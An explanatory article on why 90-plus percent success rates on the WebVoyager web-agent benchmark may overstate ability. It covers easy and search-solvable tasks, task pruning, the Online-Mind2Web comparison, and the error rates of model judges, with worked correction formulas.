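# Benchmark saturation and the reliability of 90 percent success rates on web benchmarks

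## What does a 90 percent success rate on a web benchmark report?

A web benchmark is a set of tasks for testing web agents, which are AI systems that complete tasks by operating a web browser step by step. Most of the tasks are small errands, such as finding a recipe, checking the price of a flight or looking up a product. A developer runs the agent on the tasks, and a judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or a language model, decides whether each attempt succeeded. The developer then publishes the success rate, which is the share of attempted tasks that the judge graded as completed.

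In late 2024 and early 2025, several developers published success rates close to 90 percent on one such benchmark, WebVoyager. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) argued in *An Illusion of Progress* that rates this high gave reason to doubt the benchmark. Scores have since risen further, and by October 2026 Steel.dev's leaderboard included one above 99 percent.

### One task, from instruction to verdict

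*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a web agent and a benchmark for testing it, both called WebVoyager. In one task, the agent has to find the Smart Folio, an iPad cover, on Apple's website and check the closest pickup location to zip code 90038, in Los Angeles.

The agent consists of a model, GPT-4 Turbo with vision, and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, prompts, step limits and retries. The harness opens the page, takes a screenshot and draws a numbered box around most of the links, buttons and text fields. The model receives this picture and the text of the boxed elements. It writes a short line of reasoning and then one action: click a numbered element, type into one, scroll, wait, go back, go to Google Search, or answer. The harness carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. If the action causes an error, the model receives the error message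 and can try again, which uses up a step. The loop ends when the model answers or has taken 15 steps. In the Smart Folio attempt, the agent went through Apple's pages and answered "Apple Tower Theatre", the name of an Apple shop in the city.

A trajectory is the record of one attempt (the actions, the screenshots and any final answer). He et al. relied mainly on human graders, who reviewed the whole trajectory and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had completed the task. The graders did not penalize an inefficient attempt if the agent finished within the step limit.

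Human grading is slow, so the same team also tried GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, as a judge. It received the instruction, the agent's answer and the screenshots, and had to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict of success or no success. Its prompt said to fail a two-part task if either part was missing. It also said to trust the screenshots if they contradicted the answer, but to believe the answer about anything they didn't show, such as a shop's name that had never appeared on screen. On 300 tasks, its agreement rate, the share of attempts on which a judge and human graders give the same verdict, was 85.3 percent with all the screenshots and 75.3 percent with only the last one.

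### Live sites and copies

In June 2025 the developers of another web agent, Aime Browser-Use, ran the Smart Folio task again and also recorded a success. The answers in the two runs may have differed, because the nearest shop with the cover in stock can change from day to day.

WebVoyager is a live benchmark, meaning that its tasks take place on real websites that change. He and colleagues chose live sites because users have to deal with their pop-ups, floating ads and constant redesigns. A sandbox benchmark uses copied or simulated sites that stay fixed, so two teams can run the same test a year apart. WebArena, the best-known example, runs on self-hosted imitations of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository. Xue and colleagues point out that sandboxes lack variety because a full replica of a modern website is very hard to build. They also describe an older, offline kind of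 benchmark that stores only portions of websites, so an agent cannot explore and can only follow the path that an annotator recorded.

The choice between the two kinds makes a large difference to the success rate. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reported that the company's browser agent, Operator, scored 87 percent on WebVoyager and 58.1 percent on WebArena. People scored 78.2 percent on WebArena. OpenAI listed no human score for WebVoyager, so its results don't show whether 87 percent is better or worse than a person would do. It described most WebVoyager tasks as "relatively simple".

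### How He and colleagues built WebVoyager

The benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 websites. Three are Google's search, flight and map services. The other twelve cover shopping (Amazon, Apple), hotels (Booking), news and sport (BBC News, ESPN), recipes (Allrecipes), online courses (Coursera), reference (Wolfram Alpha, Cambridge Dictionary), research papers (ArXiv), and shared code and models (GitHub, Huggingface). The benchmark leaves out sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out), which excludes a good deal of what people do online.

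A language model wrote most of the tasks. The team first adapted seed tasks for five of the sites by hand from Mind2Web, an earlier collection written by crowdworkers. They showed samples of these to GPT-4 Turbo and had it generate about 100 more, which they checked and rewrote where necessary. They then used examples from the enlarged pool for further rounds of generation. Tasks from these later rounds went straight into the pool, and people checked only that the tasks did not repeat each other much and that the answers existed on the websites.

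Each task also needed a label, the answer the benchmark treats as correct. Only 22.3 percent of the tasks, or roughly 143, have a "golden" answer, a complete list of acceptable responses that should stay stable in the short term. The others have a "possible" answer, one that was right at the time. Some of these tasks ask for a summary, some have too many correct answers to list, and some concern information that changes, such as flight prices. For about 500 of the 643 tasks, a judge therefore has to form an opinion about the agent's answer because comparing it with a key isn't enough.

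### The scores, 2024 to 2026

The agent that He and colleagues built completed 59.1 percent of the tasks according to human judges and 57.1 percent according to GPT-4V. The version of ChatGPT with built-in browsing that they used for comparison completed 30.8 percent.

Agent-E, which appeared in July 2024, reads the text of web pages and does not look at screenshots. Steel.dev lists it at 73.2 percent. *Agent-E* (2024) reports very uneven results across websites, including 85.7 percent on Coursera and 27.3 percent on Booking. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, reports that people graded all the attempts by Agent-E and by Google's Project Mariner, a prototype that operated the Chrome browser.

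*Introducing Gemini 2.0* (Hassabis, 2024) announced a score of 83.5 percent for Mariner in December 2024, using "a single agent setup". The AI Agent Index's *Mariner* entry records 90.5 percent, and Hassabis's wording suggests that this higher score came from a more elaborate setup. Google shut Mariner down in May 2026 (Android Authority, *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears*, 2026). The open-source agent Browser Use reached 89.1 percent on 586 tasks in December 2024. A language model graded its attempts, and people then rechecked those marked as failed or unknown (Zunic, *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*). Operator scored 87 percent in January 2025. GPT-4o judged the attempts, each task got one attempt of up to 200 steps, and the developers had removed 35 broken tasks (OpenAI, *CUA eval extra information*, 2025).

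Those scores provoked the doubt. The table shows some of the scores developers have reported since. The row for Aime comes from its developers' own page, the last row from the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), and the rest from Steel.dev's leaderboard.

| Reported | Web agent | Success rate | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Surfer-H | 92.2% | Up to ten attempts, with GPT-4o checking answers during the run |
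| June 2025 | Aime Browser-Use | 92.3% | 627 tasks, some with new dates |
| July 2025 | Magnitude | 93.9% | Model: Claude Sonnet 4 |
| October 2025 | Surfer 2 | 97.1% | Four models, one of which checks answers and triggers retries |
| March 2026 | Alumnium | 98.5% | Judge: GPT-5 |
| June 2026 | browser-control with Claude Fable 5 | 99.2% | 615 tasks; judge: GPT-5.5 |
| August 2026 | Wuying-Browser-Agent-27B | 80.6% | 643 tasks, one attempt each; in an audit of 500 attempts the judge agreed with people on 96.4% |
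| September 2026 | UI-Venus-2-27B | 93.4% | About 48 tasks removed, about 50 with new dates; judge: GPT-4o |

Each of these scores measures a whole system, including the harness. The browser-control harness scored 99.2 percent with Claude Fable 5 and 90.4 percent with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. The vendor TinyFish instead held the model constant, running its own agent and three others on Claude Sonnet. On the websites most hostile to bots, TinyFish's agent completed 84 percent of the tasks, and the best of the four completed 91 percent.

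### Four ways to reach 90 percent

Xue and colleagues write that success rates of about 90 percent "raise concerns about the difficulty and reliability of the benchmark". A high score alone is not strong evidence of a problem with the benchmark, because the agent may be good.

A published success rate of 90 percent on a 100-task benchmark can have several explanations. The agent may have completed 90 tasks, which could demand real skill with a browser or hardly any. It may have completed only 80, with a lenient judge passing half of the 20 failures. Or it may have completed 81, after which the developer excluded ten of the failed tasks as broken, leaving a score of 81 out of 90. A reader who has only the figure cannot tell whether it reflects an able agent, easy tasks, lenient grading, a changed task set or some combination of these.

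All four are real possibilities for WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues found that an agent that did little more than search Google could complete about half of a sample of the tasks. Steel.dev's notes on an agent named Notte list a success rate of 86.2 percent when the agent itself reported whether it had finished, and 79.0 percent when a separate language model decided. Grading errors inflate a score when they are false passes (failed attempts graded as successes) rather than false fails (successful attempts graded as failures). Nearly every developer since 2024 has also removed or altered some tasks. This is defensible in itself, since no agent can read a page that no longer exists, but each developer has drawn up its own list of changes.

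Easy tasks may explain why scores are high, but they cannot explain why scores rose, because the tasks were just as easy in January 2024, when He and colleagues' agent failed four in ten of them. Either the agents improved or the grading and the task set became more forgiving. On Booking, the hotel site, the original agent scored 43.2 percent, Browser Use 80 percent, and Aime Browser-Use 100 percent. Grading and pruning would have to be very loose to produce that increase alone, which suggests that the agents improved a good deal. But Aime's developers cautioned against reading much into their perfect score, because most of the Booking tasks repeat one simple workflow.

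### Validity and reliability

Xue and colleagues seem to use "reliability" to mean trustworthiness in general. In testing theory, the word refers only to whether repeating a test would give the same result. Whether the test measures what it claims to measure is a separate property, called validity. A benchmark can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high. But if its results vary widely from one run to the next, it cannot be a good measure of what it claims to measure.

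WebVoyager is meant to measure how well an agent completes users' instructions on real websites. When Zunic announced the 89.1 percent success rate, he questioned whether it does. He thinks the benchmark mostly tests planning and leaves out the technically complicated pages on which agents get stuck. If he is right, carefully repeating the test a hundred times would not help, because every run would still mostly measure planning.

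The reliability of a success rate depends largely on whether one repeats the grading or the runs. When He and colleagues had GPT-4V grade their agent's trajectories three times, the success rate varied with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. New runs differed more from the original results. *WebUncertainty* (2026) reports 50.4 percent for a reproduction of the original WebVoyager agent and 59.7 percent for Agent-E, both with GPT-4 Turbo, which are about nine and more than thirteen points below the agents' original human-graded scores. These gaps have no single clear cause, because the websites had changed in the meantime and a team presenting a rival agent has little reason to get the best results from older ones. Even so, the gaps are far larger than the differences between neighbours on the leaderboard.

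A repeat can also mean giving one agent the same task several times, which is probably what a prospective user cares about most. A 90 percent success rate is an average over tasks, some of which an agent may nearly always complete and others it may nearly always fail, so the agent won't necessarily complete a particular task nine times in ten. OpenAI published a few such trials for Operator. The agent created a shopping list in a to-do app in all ten attempts, but found a suitable townhouse in Seattle in only three of ten. It completed a search for a London concert hall in eight of ten attempts when the prompt gave the exact hours and pointed to the site's filters, and in three of ten when the prompt did not.

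## Were the WebVoyager tasks too easy?

Running a deliberately crude system on a benchmark is one way to check whether the benchmark is too easy. If the system does well, many of the tasks don't require the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. Researchers used this weak-baseline test well before current web agents existed.

A well-known case comes from natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier that saw only the second sentence. The question makes no sense without the first sentence, but the classifier still got about 67 percent of the items right in SNLI, a popular dataset. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 34 percent.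 The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences had habits, such as using "nobody" or "no" to write contradictions, and the classifier had learned to recognize them.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) define task validity as the requirement that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the capability the benchmark targets. They found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, where agents handle users' requests, and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

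### An agent that only searches Google

Xue and colleagues built a crude agent for WebVoyager that writes a Google Search query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer on that page. It does nothing else on the website, so it cannot set a filter, pick a date or follow another link.

The search-only agent completed 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks, which were drawn at random from across the 15 websites. Its attempts were graded by hand. With 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.51 × 0.49 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so the 95 percent margin of error is about 10 points either way. The true rate for the whole benchmark is therefore probably between 41 and 61 percent, a range that includes the 59.1 percent He and colleagues recorded for their full agent.

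Two WebVoyager tasks show why the rate is so high. One, meant for the sports site ESPN, is to say how many NBA teams there are and list those with "New" in their name. A single search is enough for this task because many pages contain the answer, and most people who follow basketball already know it. Another is to find the cheapest room in Jakarta for two adults for three nights from 1 January. A single search is close to useless for that task because it requires operating a booking site's calendar.

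Searching is a legitimate way to complete tasks on Google Search, one of the 15 websites, but those make up only about 7 percent of the tasks. Even if the search-only agent completed all seven or so of them in the sample, it also completed 44 of the other 93, or 47 percent.

A better objection is that searching is a perfectly good way to find things out. He and colleagues gave their own agent an action for jumping to Google when it got stuck, and a user who wants to know about NBA teams won't mind where the answer came from. The search-only agent is also less crude than an empty response, since it needs a language model to write the query and read the page. The 51 percent therefore means that about half the tasks take some skill but don't require an agent to operate a website, which is what He and colleagues set out to test.

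The figure also depends on the search tool. The version of ChatGPT that He and colleagues used for comparison relied on Bing and completed only 30.8 percent of the tasks. They blamed its inability to use the search and sorting functions of sites such as Amazon and BBC News. It completed 60.5 percent of the tasks on Google Search and 53.7 percent on Google Maps, but 9.5 percent on BBC News and 2.4 percent on Google Flights.

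Xue and colleagues suspect that WebVoyager has so many simple tasks because a language model wrote most of them. This may be part of the reason, but people write flawed test items too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeats the experiment with the missing first sentence on items written by language models, and finds shortcuts in both those and the crowdworkers' items. Another plausible reason is that WebVoyager leaves out every site that requires a login. Without an account, an agent can rarely order, post or book anything, so most of the remaining tasks involve looking things up, which search engines are designed to do.

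### What remains of a 90 percent score

Suppose the search-only agent can complete 51 of 100 tasks and another agent completes 90. If those 90 include all 51, the second agent completed 39 of the remaining 49, or about 80 percent. If it failed any of the 51, it completed more than 39 of the others, so 80 percent is its lowest possible success rate on them. Allowing for the margin of error on the 51 percent, this minimum is between 74 and 83 percent.

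The easy tasks therefore inflate the score, but they don't empty it of meaning. An agent that could do nothing except search would score around 50, and getting from there to 90 requires completing most of the tasks that a search does not solve. (All of this assumes that the grading is right.)

Gururangan and colleagues measured accuracy on hard items directly, whereas for WebVoyager we can only calculate a lower bound. They split SNLI into the items their crude classifier got right (easy) and those it got wrong (hard), then scored three strong models on each part. The best model scored 86.5 percent overall, 93.4 percent on the easy items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. The calculation used above would have given a minimum of 59 percent for the hard items. The model did better than that because some of its errors were on easy items, and the same could be true of web agents.

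Easy tasks also shrink the differences between agents. If two agents score 90 and 95 percent and both complete everything that the search-only agent can, their success rates on the other tasks are about 80 and 90 percent, twice as far apart. This can hide progress. The agent from He and colleagues, which scored 59.1 percent, might have completed as few as 17 percent of the tasks that a search doesn't solve, whereas an agent that scores 90 percent must have completed at least about 80 percent of them. Excluding the easy tasks hardly changes the results for the agents that scored 98 or 99 percent in 2026, because they completed nearly all the harder tasks too.

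### Questions a model can answer from memory

Some tasks may not require a search. For *Emergence WebVoyager*, the audit by the company Emergence AI, two people reviewed each of the 643 tasks. They concluded that about 15 percent make little use of a web agent's abilities. The answers are often fixed, well-known facts that were probably in a language model's training data or can be found with a simple search. Their examples are the world record for the men's 100 metres and the release date of the film *Guardians of the Galaxy Vol. 3*.

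The 15 percent figure is a judgement from reading the tasks. A more direct test would be to give all 643 to a language model without a browser and count its correct answers. The 15 percent also shouldn't be added to the 51 percent, because the search-only agent would presumably find most of these facts too.

An agent that answers from memory has a fair chance of passing, because He and colleagues instructed their model judge to accept claims that the screenshots neither support nor contradict.

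Still, these tasks cannot have raised the scores by much. If an agent completes 90 of every 100 tasks, including all 15 of the easy ones, it completes 75 of the other 85, or 88 percent. By the same calculation, Operator's 87 percent would fall to about 85 percent. The auditors measured 68.6 percent for Operator on their revised version of the benchmark, so most of the drop from 87 percent must have other causes. They replaced the easy tasks with harder ones, such as finding Adobe's earnings release for one quarter and reading its profit target for the next. They also required the agent to use a particular website, updated the dates and had people grade the attempts.

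### Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues responded to WebVoyager's weaknesses by building Online-Mind2Web, a live benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites. They started by picking 650 random tasks from Mind2Web, the source of WebVoyager's seed tasks, and checking whether each was still possible. About two years after Mind2Web appeared, 47 percent of the 650 tasks were invalid or had outdated reference trajectories.

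They threw out tasks with more than one reasonable interpretation, tasks that the websites no longer supported, and tasks on websites with strong protection against bots. The 300 tasks in the first published version consist of:

- 167 original Mind2Web tasks, chosen to be as different from each other as possible
- 24 Mind2Web tasks that they rewrote to make them solvable or clearer
- 34 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, an earlier adaptation of Mind2Web to live websites
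- 75 new tasks on websites with a lot of traffic

One task is to find dermatologists within 10 miles of a zip code who accept a certain insurance plan. Others are to calculate the cost of sending a three-pound package by FedEx, to solve a chess puzzle, and to make a meme with a frog in the background.

Tasks are rated easy, medium or hard by how many steps a human annotator needed to complete them. The 83 easy tasks took up to five steps, the 143 medium ones six to ten, and the 74 hard ones eleven or more. This measures length, and a short task can still be awkward for an agent if the one button it needs is hard to find. But the search-only agent did do worse on longer tasks. Xue and colleagues ran it on a sample of 33 easy, 34 medium and 33 hard tasks, and it completed nearly 50 percent of the easy ones, 18 percent of the medium ones and 3 percent of the hard ones. Its overall rate was 22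 percent, with a margin of error of about 8 points, which is too far below 51 percent to be explained by luck in the choice of tasks.

Xue and colleagues then ran six web agents on all 300 tasks. At least two people graded every attempt, and a third settled disagreements. They also built a model judge, WebJudge, to save later users the manual grading. Operator completed 61.3 percent of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use completed 56.3 percent with Claude 3.7. The other four had similar scores: SeeAct at 30.7 percent, Browser Use at 30.0, Claude Computer Use with the older Claude 3.5 at 29.0, and Agent-E at 28.0.

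SeeAct is a simple academic agent from early 2024 that some of the same researchers had worked on. They emphasized that newer agents did no better. The four scores differ by at most eight tasks out of 300, which is too little to rank them, so it is fairer to call the result a tie. A tie with a year-old research agent was still embarrassing for a product whose developer had recently announced 89 percent on WebVoyager.

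More than half of Operator's errors (57.7 percent) involved filters and sorting. When the task was to look at used Mercedes cars from 2004 to 2012, Operator set the range to 2001 to 2012. An agent can't make this mistake on a task it can finish with one search.

*Fara-7B* (2025), a Microsoft report on a small web agent of the same name, complains that about a quarter of Online-Mind2Web's instructions only ask the agent to "browse", "find" or "view" something, with no goal that a user would recognise. One example is to browse a hotel chain's credit cards. Only three tasks concern flights. Microsoft had a reason to look for faults, since the report introduces a rival benchmark, but the examples are real. Online-Mind2Web is harder than WebVoyager, and it mainly tests whether an agent can find its way around a website. It is less clear that its tasks are closer to what people would ask an agent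 to do.

### Why the scores fell

Browser Use scored 89.1 percent on WebVoyager and 30.0 percent on Online-Mind2Web, Agent-E scored 73.2 and 28.0, and Operator scored 87 and 61.3. These gaps don't show that the WebVoyager scores were wrong, because an agent can be graded correctly on both benchmarks and still score lower on the one with harder tasks.

The conditions differed as well as the tasks. Xue and colleagues started each agent on the relevant website and told it not to use Google, to isolate the skill of navigating a site. The restriction suits that purpose but fits less well with their aim of testing agents the way people really use them, since people are free to search. They also stopped Browser Use, Agent-E and SeeAct after 25 steps to save money. Browser Use took nearly twice as many steps on the tasks it failed as on those it completed, so the step limit may have caused some of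 its failures.

Agent-E is the most useful of the three cases because people graded its attempts on both benchmarks, so a lenient model judge cannot explain its 45-point drop. The drop must come from much harder tasks and conditions or far stricter grading, and the harder tasks and conditions are much more likely to account for most of a gap that size.

A smaller share of Online-Mind2Web tasks can be solved with a Google search, but this explains at most about 8 of the 26 points that Operator lost. Suppose Operator completed every WebVoyager task that the search-only agent could. It then completed about 73 percent of the others. At the same two rates, it would have scored about 79 percent on Online-Mind2Web, where a search solves 22 percent of the tasks. The rest of the drop has to come from harder tasks among those that a search doesn't solve, from the changed conditions, or from stricter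 grading.

The search-only agent completed nearly half of Online-Mind2Web's easy tasks, about the same share as on WebVoyager. With human graders and no access to Google, Operator completed 83.1 percent of the easy tasks and Claude 3.7 completed 90.4 percent. So WebVoyager looks a lot like the easy part of Online-Mind2Web, and an agent could legitimately score close to 90 percent on tasks of that kind in early 2025. This makes Operator's 87 percent on WebVoyager believable, but it doesn't do the same for Browser Use's 89 percent. The averages that Xue and colleagues give for each difficulty level imply that the four weaker agents, including Browser Use, averaged only a little over half on the easy tasks.

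The cleanest way to separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the test conditions is to have one team run the same agents on both benchmarks. *Fara-7B* reports such a comparison from late 2025, in which seven agents ran on the same software with a limit of 100 steps and three runs per benchmark. The table shows their average success rates.

| Web agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Difference (points) |
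|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with marked screenshots | 90.6% | 57.7% | 32.9 |
| o3 with marked screenshots | 79.3% | 55.4% | 23.9 |
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% | 39.4 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 70.9% | 42.9% | 28.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 66.8% | 33.9% | 32.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 66.4% | 31.3% | 35.1 |
| GPT-4o with marked screenshots | 65.1% | 34.6% | 30.5 |

Every agent scored between 24 and 39 points lower on Online-Mind2Web than on WebVoyager, which is good evidence that Xue and colleagues' results did not just come from their choice of agents or step limits. The comparison is imperfect because each benchmark came with its own model judge, GPT-4o for WebVoyager and WebJudge running on o4-mini for Online-Mind2Web. A stricter judge on Online-Mind2Web would produce a gap even if the tasks were equally hard.

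For one agent, we can guess how much the judge mattered. Browserbase had people grade Fara-7B on the same WebVoyager tasks, and they put its success rate at 62 percent, compared with 73.5 percent from the model judge. With the human figure, the gap to Online-Mind2Web shrinks from 39 points to 28. Lenient grading on WebVoyager may therefore explain a substantial part of the drop, but more than two thirds of it remains.

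The gap has narrowed since then as agents have improved. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.4 percent on WebVoyager and 83.4 percent on Online-Mind2Web for an agent built on GPT-5.4, again with each benchmark's own model judge. On Online-Mind2Web, this agent scores almost 26 points higher than the GPT-5 agent in the table, but on WebVoyager it scores less than 3 points higher, so the two would have looked nearly equal to anyone who checked only WebVoyager.

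## Did the graders pass attempts that had failed?

Most of the WebVoyager scores near 90 percent come from grading by language models. Researchers who compared such grades with human grades found many false passes and some false fails. The error in a score depends on the difference between the number of false passes and the number of false fails.

### Why WebVoyager's judge errs

WebVoyager's judge relies on the screenshots and the final answer because it gets no list of the agent's actions. WebVoyager reports that the judge agreed with human graders 85.3 percent of the time. Kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.70 between the judge and the human graders, and also 0.7 among the human graders before they discussed their differences. On this evidence, the judge looked about as good as another human grader.

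Xue and colleagues tested the same judging method on five agents' attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks and found much lower agreement with people. Agreement was 73.9 percent with GPT-4o as the judge and 78.7 percent with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

They mainly blame the agents' final answers, which often contain invented claims. In one attempt, Browser Use had to find Nissans and Hondas for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, but it listed cars in Wisconsin and California as if they were nearby. In another, it described a job listing as the most recent although it had never sorted the listings by date. The judge can easily miss the second error because its instructions tell it to accept claims that the screenshots don't contradict, and a screenshot of an unsorted list doesn't contradict the claim that a job is the newest.

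The judge may also miss mistakes in long attempts, because it gets all the screenshots at once and has to find the one that reveals the mistake among a hundred others. Operator's attempts often ran to more than 100 screenshots, and Xue et al. found that the judge agreed with people much less on the longer ones. He et al. stopped their agent after 15 steps, so their test could not have exposed this weakness.

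This probably explains part of the difference between 85.3 and 73.9 percent, but the two figures also come from different agents, tasks, models and human graders. A judge's agreement rate on one set of attempts may not hold for another agent's attempts.

An agreement rate does not show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. For the main agent that He and colleagues built, the judge's overall success rate of 57.1 percent was close to the human graders' 59.1 percent only because its errors cancelled out. The judge was too strict on Coursera (57.9 percent against 73.8 from people) and too lenient on ESPN (47.0 against 38.6). For a version of the agent that read only text, the errors did not cancel out, and the judge was too lenient overall (44.3 percent against 40.1). As a result, the gap between the two versions was 19 points under human grading but 13 under the judge.

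### From a judge's errors to a wrong score

A judge's errors change a success rate in a simple way:

observed rate = true rate × share of successes passed + (1 − true rate) × share of failures passed

The term before the plus sign counts the successes that the judge recognizes, and the term after it counts the false passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that this is a classical relation for imperfect tests. Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of such a test.

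Suppose an agent completes 75 of 100 tasks. The judge passes all 75 and also passes 15 of the 25 failures, so the observed success rate is 90 percent. Because the judge is wrong about 15 attempts, its verdicts match human verdicts 85 percent of the time, which is almost exactly the rate that He and colleagues reported for their judge.

The 90 percent score and the 85 percent agreement rate are not enough to establish that the true success rate is 75 percent. Per 100 attempts, the judge made 15 errors and rejected only ten attempts, so at most ten errors are false fails and at least five are false passes. If all 15 errors are false passes, the true rate is 75 percent. If five are false passes and ten are false fails, it is 95 percent, and other splits give rates in between. The top of this range is implausible because the judge would have to pass every failure and reject only successes.

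An agreement rate of 85 percent is also less impressive when the judge is grading a strong agent than a weak one. If an agent really completes 90 percent of its tasks, a judge that passes every attempt will agree with people 90 percent of the time.

If both shares are known, the formula can be turned around to correct a score:

true rate = (observed rate − share of failures passed) ÷ (share of successes passed − share of failures passed)

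Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) propose in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that developers have people grade a sample of the attempts, use it to estimate the shares of successes and failures that the judge passes, and publish the corrected success rate with a confidence interval. Their example is a judge that passes 90 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures. It overstates true success rates below 75 percent and understates higher ones, so a flawless agent would score only 90 percent.

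Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that WebVoyager's judge passes at least 45 percent of failed attempts. At 45 percent, a reported success rate of 90 percent would mean a true rate of about 82 percent if the judge never rejected a success. If it instead rejected 5 percent of successes, the true rate would also be 90 percent. A strong agent has many more successes than failures, so a small error rate on successes can offset a much larger one on failures.

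WebVoyager's judge gave Fara-7B a success rate of 73.5 percent and people gave it 62 percent, so the judge's errors did not cancel out. To produce this gap, the judge must have passed about 30 percent of the failed attempts, or more if it also rejected some successful ones.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when a judge can barely tell successes from failures, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The correction can also require a lot of human grading. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for the judge in their example and a reported score of 30 percent, people would have to grade about 200 attempts to get an interval narrower than ten points. The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on new attempts as on the sample, which is doubtful if the new agent takes many more steps.

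### Checking only the failures

The developers of Browser Use knew that the model judging their agent's attempts was unreliable. "The eval model is not good", Zunic wrote when announcing the agent's 89.1 percent success rate. They had therefore added a third verdict, "unknown", for attempts the judge was unsure about. But when they reviewed attempts by hand, they left out those the judge had marked as successes.

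A one-sided review like this corrects false fails but leaves false passes in place, so it can make an accurate score worse. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, and the judge passes 72 of the successes and 8 of the 20 failures. The resulting score is 80 percent, which is correct only because the judge's errors cancel out. A reviewer then checks the 20 attempts that the judge rejected, finds 8 successes among them and raises the score to 88 percent. The verdicts now match the true outcomes in 92 percent of attempts, up from 84 percent, but the score is eight points too high.

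If the people who reviewed Browser Use's attempts made no mistakes, its true success rate on those 586 tasks was at most 89.1 percent. If the judge passed 45 percent of the failed attempts, the true rate would be about 80 percent. That estimate is probably too low, since the judge could answer "unknown", which must have sent some doubtful attempts to the reviewers, and Rosset and colleagues measured the 45 percent on other attempts. With half that false-pass rate, the true rate would be about 86 percent. Checking a random hundred of the passed attempts by hand would have narrowed the range with little work.

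### WebJudge

Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge, their model judge for Online-Mind2Web, to avoid both invented answers and the overload of screenshots. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot, rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5, and keeps those that score at least 3.
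3. The model decides whether the attempt succeeded, based on the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the agent's actions.

WebJudge never receives the agent's final answer. Its instructions for Online-Mind2Web are also strict about filters. If the task asks for items from $25 to $200 and the agent sets the filter to $0 to $200, the attempt fails.

With o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7 percent of attempts, and its success rates were lower than theirs for all six agents, by 3.8 points on average. With GPT-4o, it agreed with people on 83.6 percent of attempts, and its success rates were higher than theirs for all six agents, by an average of 7.8 points.

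The published figures are enough to work out how many errors of each kind WebJudge made, because false passes and false fails add up to its disagreements with the human graders, and false passes minus false fails equals its score minus the human score. The human graders gave Operator 61.3 percent. WebJudge with GPT-4o gave it 71.8 percent and agreed with them on 81.8 percent of attempts, which means about 14 false passes and 4 false fails per 100 attempts. With o4-mini, WebJudge gave it 58.3 percent and agreed with them on 83.7 percent, which means about 7 false passes and 10 false fails. Although the agreement rates are less than two points apart, the GPT-4o version passed 37 percent of Operator's failed attempts and the o4-mini version passed 17 percent.

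For the other five agents, the o4-mini version passed between 5 and 10 percent of the failed attempts. Rosset and colleagues measured a rate of at least 22 percent for WebJudge on a different set of attempts, which also suggests that error rates from one set don't apply well to another.

WebJudge's main weakness is that it ignores the agent's answer. This protects it from invented claims, but it cannot detect when an agent finds the right page and then reports the wrong number. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this step separately on 100 tasks that involved finding specific information. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right page on 43 percent of them, and also extracted the right information on 21 percent. A judge that ignores answers would therefore suit WebVoyager badly, since most WebVoyager tasks require an answer.

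Developers still use this type of judge. In *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a WebJudge-style judge grades the Mind2Web tasks so that the score doesn't depend on the agent's own report that it finished.

### Fixed rules are too strict

Instead of a model judge, a benchmark can use a rule written for each task, such as requiring the answer to match a certain text or the agent to end on a certain page. WebArena and other sandbox benchmarks do this. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of judge with people. Six experts labelled 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models, covering five benchmarks. On the part of the collection that two people graded, they agreed 89.3 percent of the time, so we shouldn't expect even a very good judge to match one person's verdicts much more often than that.

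None of the 12 model judges tested had a precision above 70 percent. Precision is the share of passed attempts that succeeded, so at least 30 percent of the attempts each judge passed were failures. In one failed attempt, the user had asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, the agent opened the wrong product page and described it as the right one, and a judge without access to the screenshots accepted that description.

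Precision depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds, and most of the agents here failed more often than not, so these results don't imply that 30 percent of a 90 percent score is false. Suppose a judge passes 83 percent of successes and 15 percent of failures. Its precision is 70 percent when 30 percent of attempts succeed, but 98 percent when 90 percent succeed, because there are far fewer failures for it to pass.

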